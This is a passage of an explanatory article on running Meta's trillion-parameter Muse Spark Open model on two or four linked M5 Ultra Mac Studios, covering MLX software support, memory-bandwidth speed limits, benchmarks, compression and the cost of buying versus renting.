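Apple developed most of the technology behind the two-Mac setup, and much of it existed before October. RDMA over Thunderbolt came with macOS 26.2. According to the MLX release notes (2026), the February 2026 releases gave JACCL "much faster bandwidth" on macOS 26.3 and later, then further improvements for machines connected in a mesh. JACCL became a separate library in April. By its developer conference, Apple could show Kimi 2.6, another trillion-parameter model, running on four Macs.

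Each new model also needs its own code. MLX LM cannot run a model without code that describes how its layers work, and it needs further code for dividing those layers between machines. The release notes collected by Releasebot show developers adding this code for dividing layers one model at a time, including GLM and OpenAI's gpt-oss in January and Qwen 3.5 in March. Apple did not do all of this work, since MLX LM is open source and a first-time contributor wrote the code for gpt-oss.

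Someone must have written the equivalent for Muse Spark Open, and someone had to convert the weights to NVFP4. Apple used the MLX version from launch day for its tests. Meta says in its announcement that the model "was optimized to run on Mac Studio with M5 Ultra" with the latest MLX, but not who optimized it. The announcement's "MLX Adapter" link leads to MLX LM, the same package that runs all the other models, rather than to software made for this one.

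Meta is much more specific about its work for Nvidia and AMD chips. PyTorch's post describes that work and also mentions optimizations for Intel, but it doesn't mention Apple. That suggests Apple's engineers did most of the Mac-specific work, although a post about PyTorch would be unlikely to discuss MLX anyway.

Meta supplied the model and tested it locally on the Macs. It used Muse Code, its coding tool, to have the model fix bugs and add features in an iPhone app and operate the video editor DaVinci Resolve. Its engineers may also have given Apple early access to the weights, helped choose which parts to compress, or written some of the MLX code.

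Neither company appears to have published a breakdown of the joint work, so it isn't clear how much of the "optimization" went beyond adding support for a new model. The best place to check is MLX LM's public change history, which records who submitted each piece of code. It wouldn't show any private advice from Meta's engineers or any changes Apple made inside macOS.

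## How fast the model runs and what limits it

In Apple's own tests, Muse Spark Open generated about 25 tokens per second on two linked Mac Studios and about 37 on four. The 512GB Mac Studio went on sale on 28 October 2026, but nobody outside Apple appears to have published a speed test of the model on linked M5 Ultra machines since then.

Suppose the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and 100 tokens of code in the leap-year example. Two Macs would take about 24 seconds to write these, and four would take about 16. The wait before the first token hardly matters for such a short request, but it reaches 40.6 seconds on four Macs when the prompt is 65,536 tokens long.

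### Apple's tests

Apple timed the models with `mlx_lm.benchmark`, a command that comes with MLX LM. Its article prints the version for Qwen 3.8, one of the two smaller models in the tests:

```bash
mlx_lm.benchmark --model Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B -p 8192 -g 128 -b 1
```

The three numbers set the prompt length, the number of tokens to generate and the number of simultaneous requests. Apple used prompts of 8,192 and 65,536 tokens, and included the longer one because coding agents often need a large context. It ran Muse Spark Open in 4-bit NVFP4, Mistral Medium 3.5 in 8 bits and Qwen 3.8 in 16 bits.

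With an 8,192-token prompt, Muse Spark Open generated 24.99 tokens per second on two Macs and 36.73 on four. Apple's chart covers both pipeline and tensor parallelism on two Macs but only tensor parallelism on four, so the four-Mac figure is for tensor parallelism. The two-Mac figure most likely is too, since using the same method makes for a natural comparison. If it was for pipeline parallelism, part of the speedup would be due to the change of method rather than the extra Macs.

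In *Muse Spark Open*, Fernandez (2026) warns buyers not to estimate the speed of two Macs by halving Apple's figure for four. Halving would give about 18 tokens per second, well below the measured speed.

Apple points out that 36 tokens per second is well above reading speed. So is 25, but a faster reasoning model still saves time, because people wait for it to finish and don't read most of what it writes. The tests are also too short to show whether the machines slow down as they heat up, since 128 tokens take about five seconds on two Macs.

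### The limit set by memory

Apple's copy averages 4.8 bits per parameter, so the active parameters take up about 25GB. An M5 Ultra needs about 21 milliseconds to read them for each token, which limits it to about 47 tokens per second, however fast it does the arithmetic.

Pipeline parallelism doesn't raise this limit, but tensor parallelism does, because the Macs read the weights at the same time. The limit doubles to about 94 tokens per second on two Macs and rises to about 189 on four.

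The measured speeds are only 27 percent of the ceiling on two machines and 19 percent on four. A model on a single chip can get much closer. *Muse-Glimmer-30B-NVFP4A16 (calibrated)*, the page for a 4-bit copy of Meta's smaller open model, gives the same calculation for Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 graphics card. The card has to read 16.85GB for each token and can read about 1,633GB per second, so the ceiling is about 97 tokens per second. The model wrote 74.7, or 77 percent of that. (The 1,633GB is what the card achieved in a test. The 1.2TB for the M5 Ultra is Apple's specification, and the chip probably reads somewhat less in practice.)

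Part of the difference may be that Muse Spark Open reads more than 25GB per token. If only the experts are in 4-bit form, as the size of Apple's copy suggests, the total is about 48GB, of which the shared parts make up 34GB. This nearly halves every ceiling:

| Setup | Ceiling at 25GB per token | Ceiling at 48GB per token | Apple's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Macs, tensor parallelism | 94 | 50 | 24.99 |
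| Four Macs, tensor parallelism | 189 | 100 | 36.73 |

The ceiling for a pipeline would fall from 47 to 25 tokens per second. A pipeline could then reach 24.99 only if it wasted no time, which is another reason to think that figure comes from tensor parallelism.

For each new token, the model also reads the keys and values it has stored for earlier tokens. If most layers keep only a short window of text, the model reads about 4GB more per token with a context of 65,536 tokens than with one of 8,192. On two Macs, that would lower the speed from 25 to about 24 tokens per second. If every layer kept the whole context, the speed would be about 22.

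### Why four Macs aren't twice as fast as two

Doubling the number of machines makes the model only 1.47 times as fast. At Apple's speeds, each token takes 40.0 milliseconds on two Macs and 27.2 on four. Suppose that some of this time goes on work the Macs divide between them, which halves when the number of Macs doubles, and that the rest stays the same. Only one split fits both measurements:

| | Divided work | Fixed delay | Total per token |
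|---|---|---|---|
| Two Macs | 25.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 40.0 ms |
| Four Macs | 12.8 ms | 14.4 ms | 27.2 ms |

On four Macs, more than half of the generation time is delay that extra machines can't reduce. Even with an unlimited number of Macs, the model would generate at most about 69 tokens per second.

Most of the fixed delay probably comes from the exchanges in which the Macs add up their partial results. If there are 124 exchanges per token, 14.4 milliseconds works out to 116 microseconds each. The connection itself would account for less than 50 microseconds of that, by Geerling's figure. The rest would include the handover inside each Mac and any time one Mac spends waiting for a slower one. Every Mac also does some small jobs in full, such as rescaling the list of 8,192 numbers before each part of a layer, so these jobs take as long on four machines as on two.

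With the work divided, two M5 Ultras could read 61GB in 25.6 milliseconds at full speed. If the model needs 25GB per token, the chips are achieving about 41 percent of their advertised bandwidth, which would be poor. If it needs 48GB, they are achieving 78 percent, almost the same as the Nvidia card running Muse Glimmer. The 48GB figure is more plausible, which supports the idea that Apple compressed only the experts.

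Two measurements aren't enough to test the assumption behind the split, though. An exchange among four Macs probably takes longer than one between two, since each machine must collect results from three others. In that case, divided work would take up more of the time on two Macs, and fixed delay less. Cutting each expert into four pieces may also leave each chip with jobs too small to keep it busy, so the time spent on divided work would fall by less than half.

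Apple's four M3 Ultras ran Qwen 3.6 nearly three times as fast as one did, partly because Qwen 3.6 is a dense model, and more of a dense model's work can be divided among machines. Muse Spark Open has about thirty times as many parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token, so each Mac quickly finishes reading its share and then has to wait for the other.

### Writing more than one token at a time

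The memory ceiling applies when the chips read the weights again for every token. Speculative decoding avoids this by having a small, fast model predict the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the predictions in a single pass through its weights and keeps those before the first wrong one. On the Nvidia card, this raised Muse Glimmer from 74.7 to 139.3 tokens per second, well above the ceiling of 97.

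Muse Spark Open would probably gain less. Muse Glimmer is a dense model, so checking five tokens uses the same weights as writing one. In a mixture of experts, the router picks eight experts for each token in every layer. If it spread its choices evenly, five tokens would need about 38 different experts per layer, so the Macs would have to read nearly five times as many expert weights. They would still read the shared weights only once, and they could exchange the results for all five tokens together. Exchanges take up so much of the time on linked Macs that combining them could be the larger benefit.

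The same reasoning applies when several people use the Macs at once. Total output would rise because their requests would share the fixed delay and the reading of the shared parts, but the gain would be limited because each person's tokens would mostly need different experts. Apple tested only one request at a time.

### Why reading the prompt takes computing power

Memory speed matters much less when the model reads a long prompt, because the chip can use each weight it fetches for thousands of tokens before fetching the next one. In *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, Willison describes an experiment by EXO Labs, the company behind the exo clustering program. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, read the prompt and sent the stored keys and values to an M3 Ultra Mac Studio, which wrote the answer. The Spark can do 100 trillion operations per second, compared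 with the Mac's 26 trillion, but reads only 273GB per second from memory, compared with the Mac's 819GB. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the combination was 2.8 times as fast.

The M5 Ultra needs such a partner much less. Apple (2026) advertises it at 4.3 times the peak AI computing power of the M3 Ultra, which would be about 110 trillion operations per second if Apple measured both chips the same way. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. For Muse Spark Open that is 84 billion operations. One M5 Ultra could finish them in less than a millisecond, but it needs at least 21 milliseconds to read the weights for the same token.

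A prompt of 65,536 tokens needs 65,536 times as much arithmetic as a single token, or about 5.5 quadrillion operations. Four M5 Ultras would take about 12 seconds to do this at peak speed. Each machine could read its quarter of the weights in a tenth of a second. Even if the software processed the prompt in 32 portions and reread the weights for each one, reading would take only about 3 seconds.

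Apple's 40.6 seconds, or about 1,600 tokens per second across the four machines, is more than three times the estimated 12-second minimum for the arithmetic. Chips rarely sustain their peak speed, and the estimate leaves out attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. In the 16 layers where attention covers the whole context, doubling the length of the prompt quadruples the number of comparisons. With four Macs connected in a ring, the exchanges between them could take about another 10 seconds.

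Voorhees reports that splitting the model across Macs makes the first token arrive up to 1.8 times as fast for very large contexts, but doesn't give the baseline. If the comparison is between two Macs and four, two would need about 73 seconds to read 65,536 tokens. Extra machines would then speed up reading a prompt more than writing, as expected when arithmetic takes up most of the reading time.

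### What the Neural Accelerators change

The M5 generation's graphics chip has Neural Accelerators, circuits built to multiply matrices, or tables of numbers. Reading a prompt consists mostly of this operation, with the weights in one table and the tokens in the other. The M3 Ultra's graphics chip used its general-purpose circuits for this. MLX uses the Neural Accelerators through Metal 4, Apple's software for programming its graphics chips, according to an earlier Apple article about the M5.

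In Apple's October tests, a single M5 Ultra produced the first token up to 4.6 times as fast as an M3 Ultra. This is close to the 4.3-fold increase in peak computing power, which fits the claim that arithmetic limits this phase. The M5 Ultra generated later tokens only 1.6 times as fast. Memory bandwidth rose from 819GB to 1.2TB per second, a factor of about 1.5, which explains most of that improvement but perhaps not all.

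Both comparisons used Qwen 3.8 and Mistral Medium 3.5, which fit on one machine. The new chip would probably speed up Muse Spark Open by less than 4.6 times, because the Neural Accelerators don't speed up the cables between the two Macs. Users would notice the difference mainly with long prompts. The fourteen-token leap-year request involves too little arithmetic for the accelerators to matter.

### Power

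Apple gives a peak of about 300W for an M5 Ultra Mac Studio and 200W for one with an M3 Ultra. These figures also come from running Qwen and Mistral on a single machine, with 65,536 tokens of context. If Muse Spark Open draws as much, two Macs would use up to 600W and four up to 1,200W, which is about as much as a toaster. Apple says one machine uses a fraction of the power of a toaster.

At those rates, four Macs would generate text faster than two but use more energy per token, about 33 joules instead of 24. A million tokens would take about 11 hours and 6.7 kilowatt-hours on two machines, or about 8 hours and 9.1 kilowatt-hours on four. Actual energy use is probably lower, since 300W is a peak and the chips spend part of the time on each token waiting for one another.

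The M5 Ultra draws about 1.5 times as much power as the M3 Ultra and generates tokens 1.6 times as fast, so it uses about the same energy per generated token. Processing a long prompt may take only a third as much energy, because the M5 Ultra does it up to 4.6 times as fast.

### Independent tests

Reviewers have tested single M5 Ultra machines with smaller models. Viticci (2026), in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, compared a 256GB M5 Ultra with a 512GB M3 Ultra over four days. Agents on the newer Mac began to respond sooner and stayed fast as their context grew, which agrees with the direction of Apple's claims about both phases. A PC with an RTX 5090 still outperformed the M5 Ultra, and Viticci attributed this to the card's higher memory bandwidth.

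RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) lists one user's result for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next on a single machine, which generated 96.5 tokens per second with 128,000 tokens of context after reading the prompt at about 4,100 tokens per second. RigBase checked these numbers against the original post but didn't repeat the test. They aren't comparable with Apple's results for Muse Spark Open because Qwen3.8 Flash-Next is much smaller and the user had turned on multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which the model makes its own guesses.

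Tests by the site Tom's Hardware show why the bandwidth calculation gives only an upper limit on speed. The site compared an older Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip to a computer with Nvidia's GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark. The Mac has about twice the memory bandwidth, but it generated text 1.8 times as fast with one model and only 1.5 times as fast with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is a mixture-of-experts model like Muse Spark Open.

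On 10 November, Tom's Hardware returned to the subject with *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, which covers Qwen 3.8 and two larger models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, on one 256GB M5 Ultra machine. The M5 Ultra has more than four times the GB10's memory bandwidth, but the article cautions that real performance can differ greatly from the specifications. According to its headline, the larger models need carefully chosen software settings because MLX is still maturing. Careful settings would matter at least as much for a model split across several Macs.

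None of these tests covers Muse Spark Open or linked M5 Ultras. A month after the launch, KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026), an article on a Korean Apple news site, still relied on Apple's figures. The benchmark tool is free, so anyone with four 256GB machines could have repeated Apple's test in October, but few people own four. Hardware delays have held up the two-machine version. Tom's Hardware put the delivery time for a 512GB Mac Studio at 13 to 15 weeks, so one ordered on the day of its article would arrive in February 2027.

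## What the model can do when run at a desk

Meta has described Muse Spark Open doing two jobs on Mac Studios, changing an iPhone app and editing video. It did both through Muse Code, Meta's coding agent, which runs the model's commands in other programs and returns the results to the model.

### An iPhone app and a video edit

The model worked on Ice Cubes, an open-source app for the social network Mastodon. It fixed bugs, added features and did a full build, which turns the source code into a runnable app. Building an iPhone app requires Apple's Xcode, which runs only on Macs, so the model and the tools it needed could both run at the same desk.

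A successful build rules out the many mistakes that stop code from compiling, but it doesn't prove that a bug is gone or that a new feature works well. Meta writes of "shipping real iOS changes" but doesn't identify the changes or say whether the app's maintainers accepted them.

In the video job, the model went through footage in DaVinci Resolve frame by frame, picked the strongest moments and cropped them to a vertical format. The result is harder to judge than a build because no automatic check can show whether it picked the best moments. A minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames. Even at only 100 tokens per frame, four Macs would need almost two minutes to read them all, so the model may have looked at only a sample.

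Meta doesn't say how long either job took, how many attempts were made, whether any failed, or what precision the weights were. If it used two Macs, it almost certainly ran the 4-bit copy, because the original doesn't fit. Meta writes that it tested "a range of agentic workflows" but describes only these two, which were presumably among the better ones. They are good evidence that the model can do this kind of work at a desk, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

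### Pictures, sound and video through MLX

The video job is also the best evidence that the model can take images as input on a Mac. Meta says everything ran on the device, so something in its setup must have passed frames to the model.

The software Meta recommends may not handle images or sound. The announcement links to MLX LM, which Apple built for text. Developers have usually run image models on Macs with a separate package, MLX-VLM. Meta doesn't specify which kinds of input work through MLX, and neither of its examples clearly involves sound. Someone who wants to give the model recorded meetings should test that before buying two computers. A separate speech-recognition program could turn the recordings into text first, but the model would lose tone of voice and other sounds.

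### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks give a better idea of how often the model succeeds. Aleinikov (2026), in *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*, compares it with two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. Four of Meta's own results are the most useful for someone who wants a coding agent or office assistant:

| Test | What the model has to do | Muse Spark Open | Against GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 |
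|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete technical tasks by typing commands | 76.4 | Behind both |
| DeepSWE | Carry out long programming jobs | 60 | Behind both |
| MCP-Atlas | Choose and use outside tools | 89.2 | Ahead of both |
| JobBench | Do professional work with tools | 61.8 | Ahead of both |

Meta's model scored 76.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, equivalent to solving 68 of its 89 tasks. Meta reports 85.0 percent for Kimi K3, or about 76 tasks. Meta's model also trails both Chinese models on GDPVal-AA, a test of professional work, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026). That makes its lead in office work less secure than JobBench alone would suggest.

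These comparisons depend partly on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and passes back the results. Meta ran the competing models in its own harness, and as Aleinikov points out, both Chinese companies report higher Terminal-Bench scores for their models than Meta does. Moonshot's figure for Kimi K3 is 88.3, according to 老编聊科技's *Kimi K3实测* (2026). Muse Spark Open's results will probably change too if a buyer runs it in an agent program other than Muse Code.

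GodelNumbering, a Hacker News commenter, objects to Meta's Terminal-Bench setup for an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.1. Meta let each task use up to six processor cores and 8GB of memory. None of the 89 tasks officially allows six cores, and only eight allow that much memory. If Meta kept these settings in October, its scores are comparable with those it measured for other models in the same way, but not with those on the official leaderboard.

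Meta's *Muse Spark* product page lists a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 88.8 for the closed Muse Spark 1.3, a newer version than the 1.2 that Meta adapted for open release. People who run the model at home therefore get a noticeably weaker coder than Meta's customers do. The extra safety training probably doesn't explain the gap, since the open model scores 61.8 on JobBench, almost the same as the 61.6 Meta lists for the closed Muse Spark 1.2. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on a broad index of ability by about one point.

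### The most capable US open-weight model?

That index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models and combines the results into one score. On 15 October, before it had ranked Meta's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) named Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the leading US open-weight model, with a score of 26. Muse Spark Open scored 39, so Meta's claim was clearly true that day.

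智东西's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026) calls Meta's model the strongest US open-source model, but its launch-day ranking places several Chinese models higher, with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46, GLM 5.3 at 45 and Ling 3.1 Flash at 41. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ties with Meta at 39. Kimi K3 scored 44. Lambert still considers the release important for American open models. Without it and the American start-up Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

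Meta's lead appears to have lasted about a month. On 5 November, the American company Thinking Machines introduced Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31 on a newer version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) concluded that it would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) promised the weights for the following week. The November list in Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* covers only models with downloadable weights. It includes Inkling 2 Small and names several outside companies that host it.

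The newer version of the index is harder, so a score of 31 on it can't be compared directly with a 39 on the older version. GLM 5.3 fell from 45 to 32, MiMo-V2.6-Pro from 46 to 30, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL from 26 to 14. A similar drop of 12 to 16 points from 39 would put Muse Spark Open between 23 and 27.

Two Mac Studios can also run other models. GLM 5.3 has 753 billion parameters, fewer than Muse Spark Open, and would take up about 424GB at 4.5 bits per parameter. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion and would take up about 334GB at the same precision, so it should fit on a single 512GB machine. It should also be faster because it uses only 17 billion parameters per token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would be too large for two Macs even at 4 bits per parameter.

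Meta's claim that Muse Spark Open is "the first model in its class to run on your desktop" holds only if the class is defined narrowly. In August, MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* reported that GLM 5.2, with 744 billion parameters, had reached 17 tokens per second on one older Mac Studio. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open only somewhat above GLM 5.2.

There are still reasons to choose Meta's model. It did best of the three in Meta's tests of tool use, and it accepts audio and video on hardware where the software supports them. Aleinikov notes that it also wrote about half as many tokens as GLM 5.3 in Artificial Analysis' tests, which saves a lot of waiting on a computer that writes 25 tokens per second.

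### Whether the scores apply to the 4-bit copy

Neither Meta nor Apple appears to have published benchmark scores for the 4-bit copy that runs on the Macs, or a comparison of its answers with those of the original on the same tasks.

Results for similar models are fairly reassuring. In 2025, Nvidia converted DeepSeek R1, another large mixture of experts, from 8 bits to NVFP4 and reported a loss of about one percentage point or less on most tests. But Nvidia designed the format and has an interest in good results, and its tests were mostly separate questions in mathematics, science and programming, whereas an agent works through a long series of steps. NVIDIA (2026) describes its 4-bit copy of Meta's smaller Muse Glimmer as ready for commercial use, but that description does not show how much the compression reduced the model's performance.

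Small losses in accuracy could matter more when the model works as an agent. If a job has 50 steps and a single failed step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about 61 percent of such jobs. If compression lowers its success rate to 98.5 percent per step, it finishes only about 47 percent. Real agents often recover from failed steps, so the true effect would be smaller, but a test made up of single questions could fail to show it.

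Muse Spark Open probably loses a modest amount of performance from compression, especially if Apple compressed only the experts. Running both versions through Terminal-Bench in the same harness would test this. Each would need several runs, because one task is worth 1.1 points and a difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance. Until someone does this, 76.4 is best read as the likely upper end of what the Macs can achieve.

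### One coding session

Suppose a programmer wants to add the leap-year function to an existing calendar app and fix a test that fails on 29 February. The agent gives the model 65,536 tokens of code and instructions, the length of Apple's longer test prompt. The model then makes six tool calls to search files, edit them and run tests. For each call it writes 500 tokens, including its reasoning, and gets 1,500 tokens back. Finally, it writes 1,000 tokens explaining the changes. In total it writes 4,000 tokens and reads 9,000 tokens of results.

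The table uses Apple's writing speeds and an assumed run time of 10 seconds for each tool. The reading times for two Macs are estimates because Apple published only the time for four.

| | Two Macs | Four Macs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the project | 73 s | 41 s |
| Reading the tool results | 10 s | 6 s |
| Writing | 160 s | 109 s |
| Running the tools | 60 s | 60 s |
| Total | About 5 minutes | About 3.5 minutes |

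These times are slightly optimistic because Apple measured the writing speeds with a shorter prompt. Most programmers would find five minutes acceptable for a job like this, though they would probably do something else while they waited. A hosted copy would be faster. According to Aleinikov, Artificial Analysis measured 102 tokens per second, and at that speed the writing would take 39 seconds.

The totals depend on the software reusing the stored context. An agent program normally sends the whole conversation again after every tool call, so this session involves seven requests, each longer than the last. If the Macs kept nothing between requests, they would read about 500,000 tokens in all, and the session would take about 13 minutes on two Macs and 8 on four. With the keys and values from earlier requests still in memory, they read only the new tokens, about 75,000 in total.

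The software can reuse earlier work only up to the point where the new request first differs from the old one. If the agent program changes something near the beginning, such as the current time in its instructions, the model has to read everything after that point again. Some programs also remove the model's earlier reasoning to save space, which changes the text in the middle. Most layers in Muse Spark Open need only recent tokens, so the software may already have discarded those layers' older keys and values. If it has, it can't go back to an earlier point in the conversation unless it saved a copy there, and the model could have to read the whole project again after a small change.

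Harder jobs take much longer because the model writes more. Inkling 2 Small wrote an average of about 150,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. At Muse Spark Open's speed, that many tokens would take 100 minutes on two Macs and 68 on four. The user can lower the reasoning effort to save time, but the work will probably be weaker, since Muse Spark Open scored its 39 at the extra-high setting.

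The Macs are better suited to jobs that nobody has to wait for. A writer at MacStories has local agents that continuously look for new notes and research material and sort them into the chapters of a long review. The agents run a smaller DeepSeek model on one older Mac Studio at about 35 tokens per second. A programmer could use Muse Spark Open similarly, giving it a list of bugs in the evening and reviewing its changes the next morning.

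## What the hardware costs against renting the model

Two 512GB Mac Studios cost $44,598 in the United States before tax, and four with 256GB cost $43,196. In October 2026, hosting companies charged $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark Open. At that price, two 512GB Macs generating output continuously would take about 13 years to produce $44,598 worth of tokens. Jobs with long inputs shorten that time considerably, but only if the owner keeps the machines busy.

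### The price of the Macs

Apple began selling the 512GB Mac Studio on 28 October. Miller (2026), in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, gives the lowest price as $22,299. The 512GB option requires the faster version of the M5 Ultra. A Mac Studio with that chip and 96GB of memory costs $6,799, and upgrading to 512GB adds $15,500. The price includes a 1TB drive, which has room for the 493GB compressed model but not for Meta's original files. A 16TB drive brings the total to $29,799 per machine.

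Estimates at launch, before Apple announced the price, put a pair at $30,000 to $40,000, which was at least $4,598 too low. Fernandez gave only a minimum of $10,998, the price of two basic M5 Ultra machines without the extra memory.

The 256GB version costs $10,799, according to the upgrade prices in TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. Upgrading from 96GB to 256GB costs $25 per gigabyte, while upgrading from 256GB to 512GB costs about $45. Four 256GB machines therefore cost $1,402 less than two 512GB machines, and they generate text about 1.5 times as fast. However, they need six cables instead of one, which would use up some of the saving.

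### The memory shortage

Memory was much cheaper in 2025. In March of that year, upgrading the M3 Ultra from 96GB to 512GB cost $4,000, which brought the price of the machine to $9,499 and a pair to $18,998. Geerling priced a cluster with 1.5TB of memory at just under $40,000 in 2025. Three of today's 512GB machines provide the same amount of memory for $66,897.

Demand from AI data centres has since made memory chips scarce. Apple stopped selling the 512GB M3 Ultra in March 2026 and the 256GB version by May, then raised most Mac and iPad prices in June. In July, Tim Cook called the situation "a hundred-year flood on the memory pricing".

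TechRadar calculates that Apple's upgrade price rose from $9.62 to $37.26 per gigabyte, a 3.9-fold increase. It also cites an estimate from the research firm IDC that memory costs rose by about 350 percent in a year, to about 4.5 times their earlier level. TechRadar concludes that Apple's increase is roughly in line with the market.

That doesn't show whether Apple is making more money from the upgrade, because the price includes a profit and Apple doesn't publish its component costs. Higher memory costs would explain the whole $27.64 increase only if Apple had been paying about $7.90 per gigabyte in 2025, when it charged $9.62. If it paid less, it now earns more on each gigabyte than it did before the shortage.

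### What hosting companies charge

MapleHill Labs' *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists five hosts on the day after the launch, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Four also offered cached input at $0.15 per million, a discount for text the host had processed in an earlier request. Fernandez found the same three prices at Together AI, Fireworks and the reseller OpenRouter later in October.

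Meta charges the same input and output prices for its closed Muse Spark models, so a customer can rent the newer Muse Spark 1.3, which is better at coding, for the price of the open model. At least two of the five hosts run Muse Spark Open in a 4-bit format, so renters don't necessarily get a more precise copy than people who run it on Macs.

### Break-even on writing alone

At the 24.99 tokens per second Apple measured, a pair of Macs running nonstop for a year would generate about 788 million tokens. Renting the model to produce the same output would cost $3,349, so the $44,598 hardware cost equals 13.3 years of rental.

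Four 256GB machines generate 36.73 tokens per second, or about 1,158 million tokens a year running continuously. Renting the model to produce that output would cost $4,923 a year, so the machines would take 8.8 years to pay for themselves.

Electricity lengthens both break-even times. At Apple's peak figure of 300W per machine, two Macs would use 5,256 kilowatt-hours a year and four would use 10,512. At an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $788 or $1,577 a year and raises the break-even times to 17.4 and 12.9 years. At 30 cents, both setups would take about 25 years to break even, because the four-Mac setup uses more electricity per token and loses its advantage. These are upper estimates, since the Macs won't draw peak power all the time.

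### Why reading changes the result

Hosts charge 3.4 times as much for an output token as for an input token. But two Macs can read an estimated 65,536 tokens in 73 seconds, based on Apple's results, which is about 36 times as fast as they write. At those speeds, an hour of reading new text replaces about $4 of rented input, while an hour of writing replaces only 38 cents of rented output. The Macs are therefore much better value for jobs like searching thousands of long documents for a few facts than for writing long reports.

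Most coding work involves both. For the calendar-app session described earlier, a host would charge about 17.5 cents: 9.4 cents for 75,000 tokens of new input, 6.4 cents for the 426,000 tokens the agent resends, and 1.7 cents, a tenth of the total, for the output.

The pair finishes one session in about five minutes, so it would complete about 104,000 a year if it ran nonstop. Renting the model for that many sessions would cost around $18,200. At that level of use, the break-even time would drop to 2.6 years, including the cost of electricity.

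Few owners have that much work. The table shows how the result changes with the type of work and the time the machines spend on it. Every row includes electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but not the power the Macs use when idle.

| Use | Two Macs | Four Macs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing all year without a pause | 17.4 years | 12.9 years |
| Coding sessions all year without a pause | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
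| Coding sessions without a pause for 2,000 hours a year | 11.2 years | 7.9 years |
| One programmer, 20 sessions on each of 250 working days | 53 years | 53 years |

The break-even time depends most on how busy the machines are. Switching from writing alone to coding sessions shortens it for a pair by a factor of almost seven, but dropping from constant use to one programmer's use makes it about 20 times as long. The programmer in the last row uses the pair for only about 5 percent of the year and would pay a host $875 for the same work.

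The conclusion is similar for harder jobs. Aleinikov reports that Muse Spark Open, at hosted prices, costs an average of $0.84 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. Even with free electricity, an owner would have to complete about 53,000 such tasks before the savings matched the price of two Mac Studios. At ten tasks per working day, that would take 21 years.

### Several requests at once

Hosting companies process many customers' requests together, and an office could do the same on its own Macs. Different requests mostly need different experts, so Apple's timings suggest that eight people using the pair at once would probably get only roughly two to four times the total output. That would reduce the 13.3-year figure to between 3 and 7 years. Each person would wait longer for an answer than they would alone. The office would also need eight requests running nearly all the time, so this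 helps most with large overnight jobs that can be split into parts.

### Resale value and running costs

The calculations so far give the Macs no resale value. If the owner sold a pair for half its price after three years, the hardware would have cost $22,299, or $7,433 a year. Renting the model for nonstop coding sessions would cost well over that, but renting it for writing alone would cost less than half of the hardware's yearly cost.

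Resale prices will depend heavily on the memory shortage. Used 512GB machines could hold their value well if it continues, but anyone who paid $15,500 for the upgrade will lose most of that money if memory becomes cheap again. A lease would avoid this risk. Apple's *Mac Studio* page advertises leases of 24 or 36 months on new Macs, though a buyer would need to check whether they cover the 512GB configuration.

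Fernandez, who writes for a web agency, says clients often budget for hardware and forget about operations. Someone has to update the software, manage access and work out why the model has slowed down. Even one hour of this work a month at $100 an hour would cost $1,200 a year, more than the electricity for a pair of Mac Studios.

### The case against buying

The simplest objection is the title of Jason Cross's Macworld article, *No, Meta's Muse will not run on your Mac*. Hardly anyone owns a suitable machine. The cheaper Mac Studio, an M5 Max model that starts at $2,499 according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio Buyer's Guide*, supports at most 128GB of memory, about a quarter of what the compressed weights need.

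Buying also ties the owner to hardware chosen for one model. Someone who rents can switch models at any time, while a Mac owner can switch only to models with downloadable weights that fit in the Macs' memory. In November, Meta released Muse Ember, a closed model that costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that it scored 36 on the company's index, probably well above what Muse Spark Open would get on the current version. At Muse Ember's output price, the 788 million tokens that a pair of Mac Studios could generate in a year would cost $394.

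Customers who let Meta train on their data can pay even less. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* lists this "contributor" version of Muse Spark 1.3 at $0.10 for input, $0.20 for output and $0.002 for cached input. At those prices, the 17.5-cent coding session would cost less than one cent. The offer doesn't help people who want a local model to protect their data, but it makes the Macs very hard to justify for work on public code.

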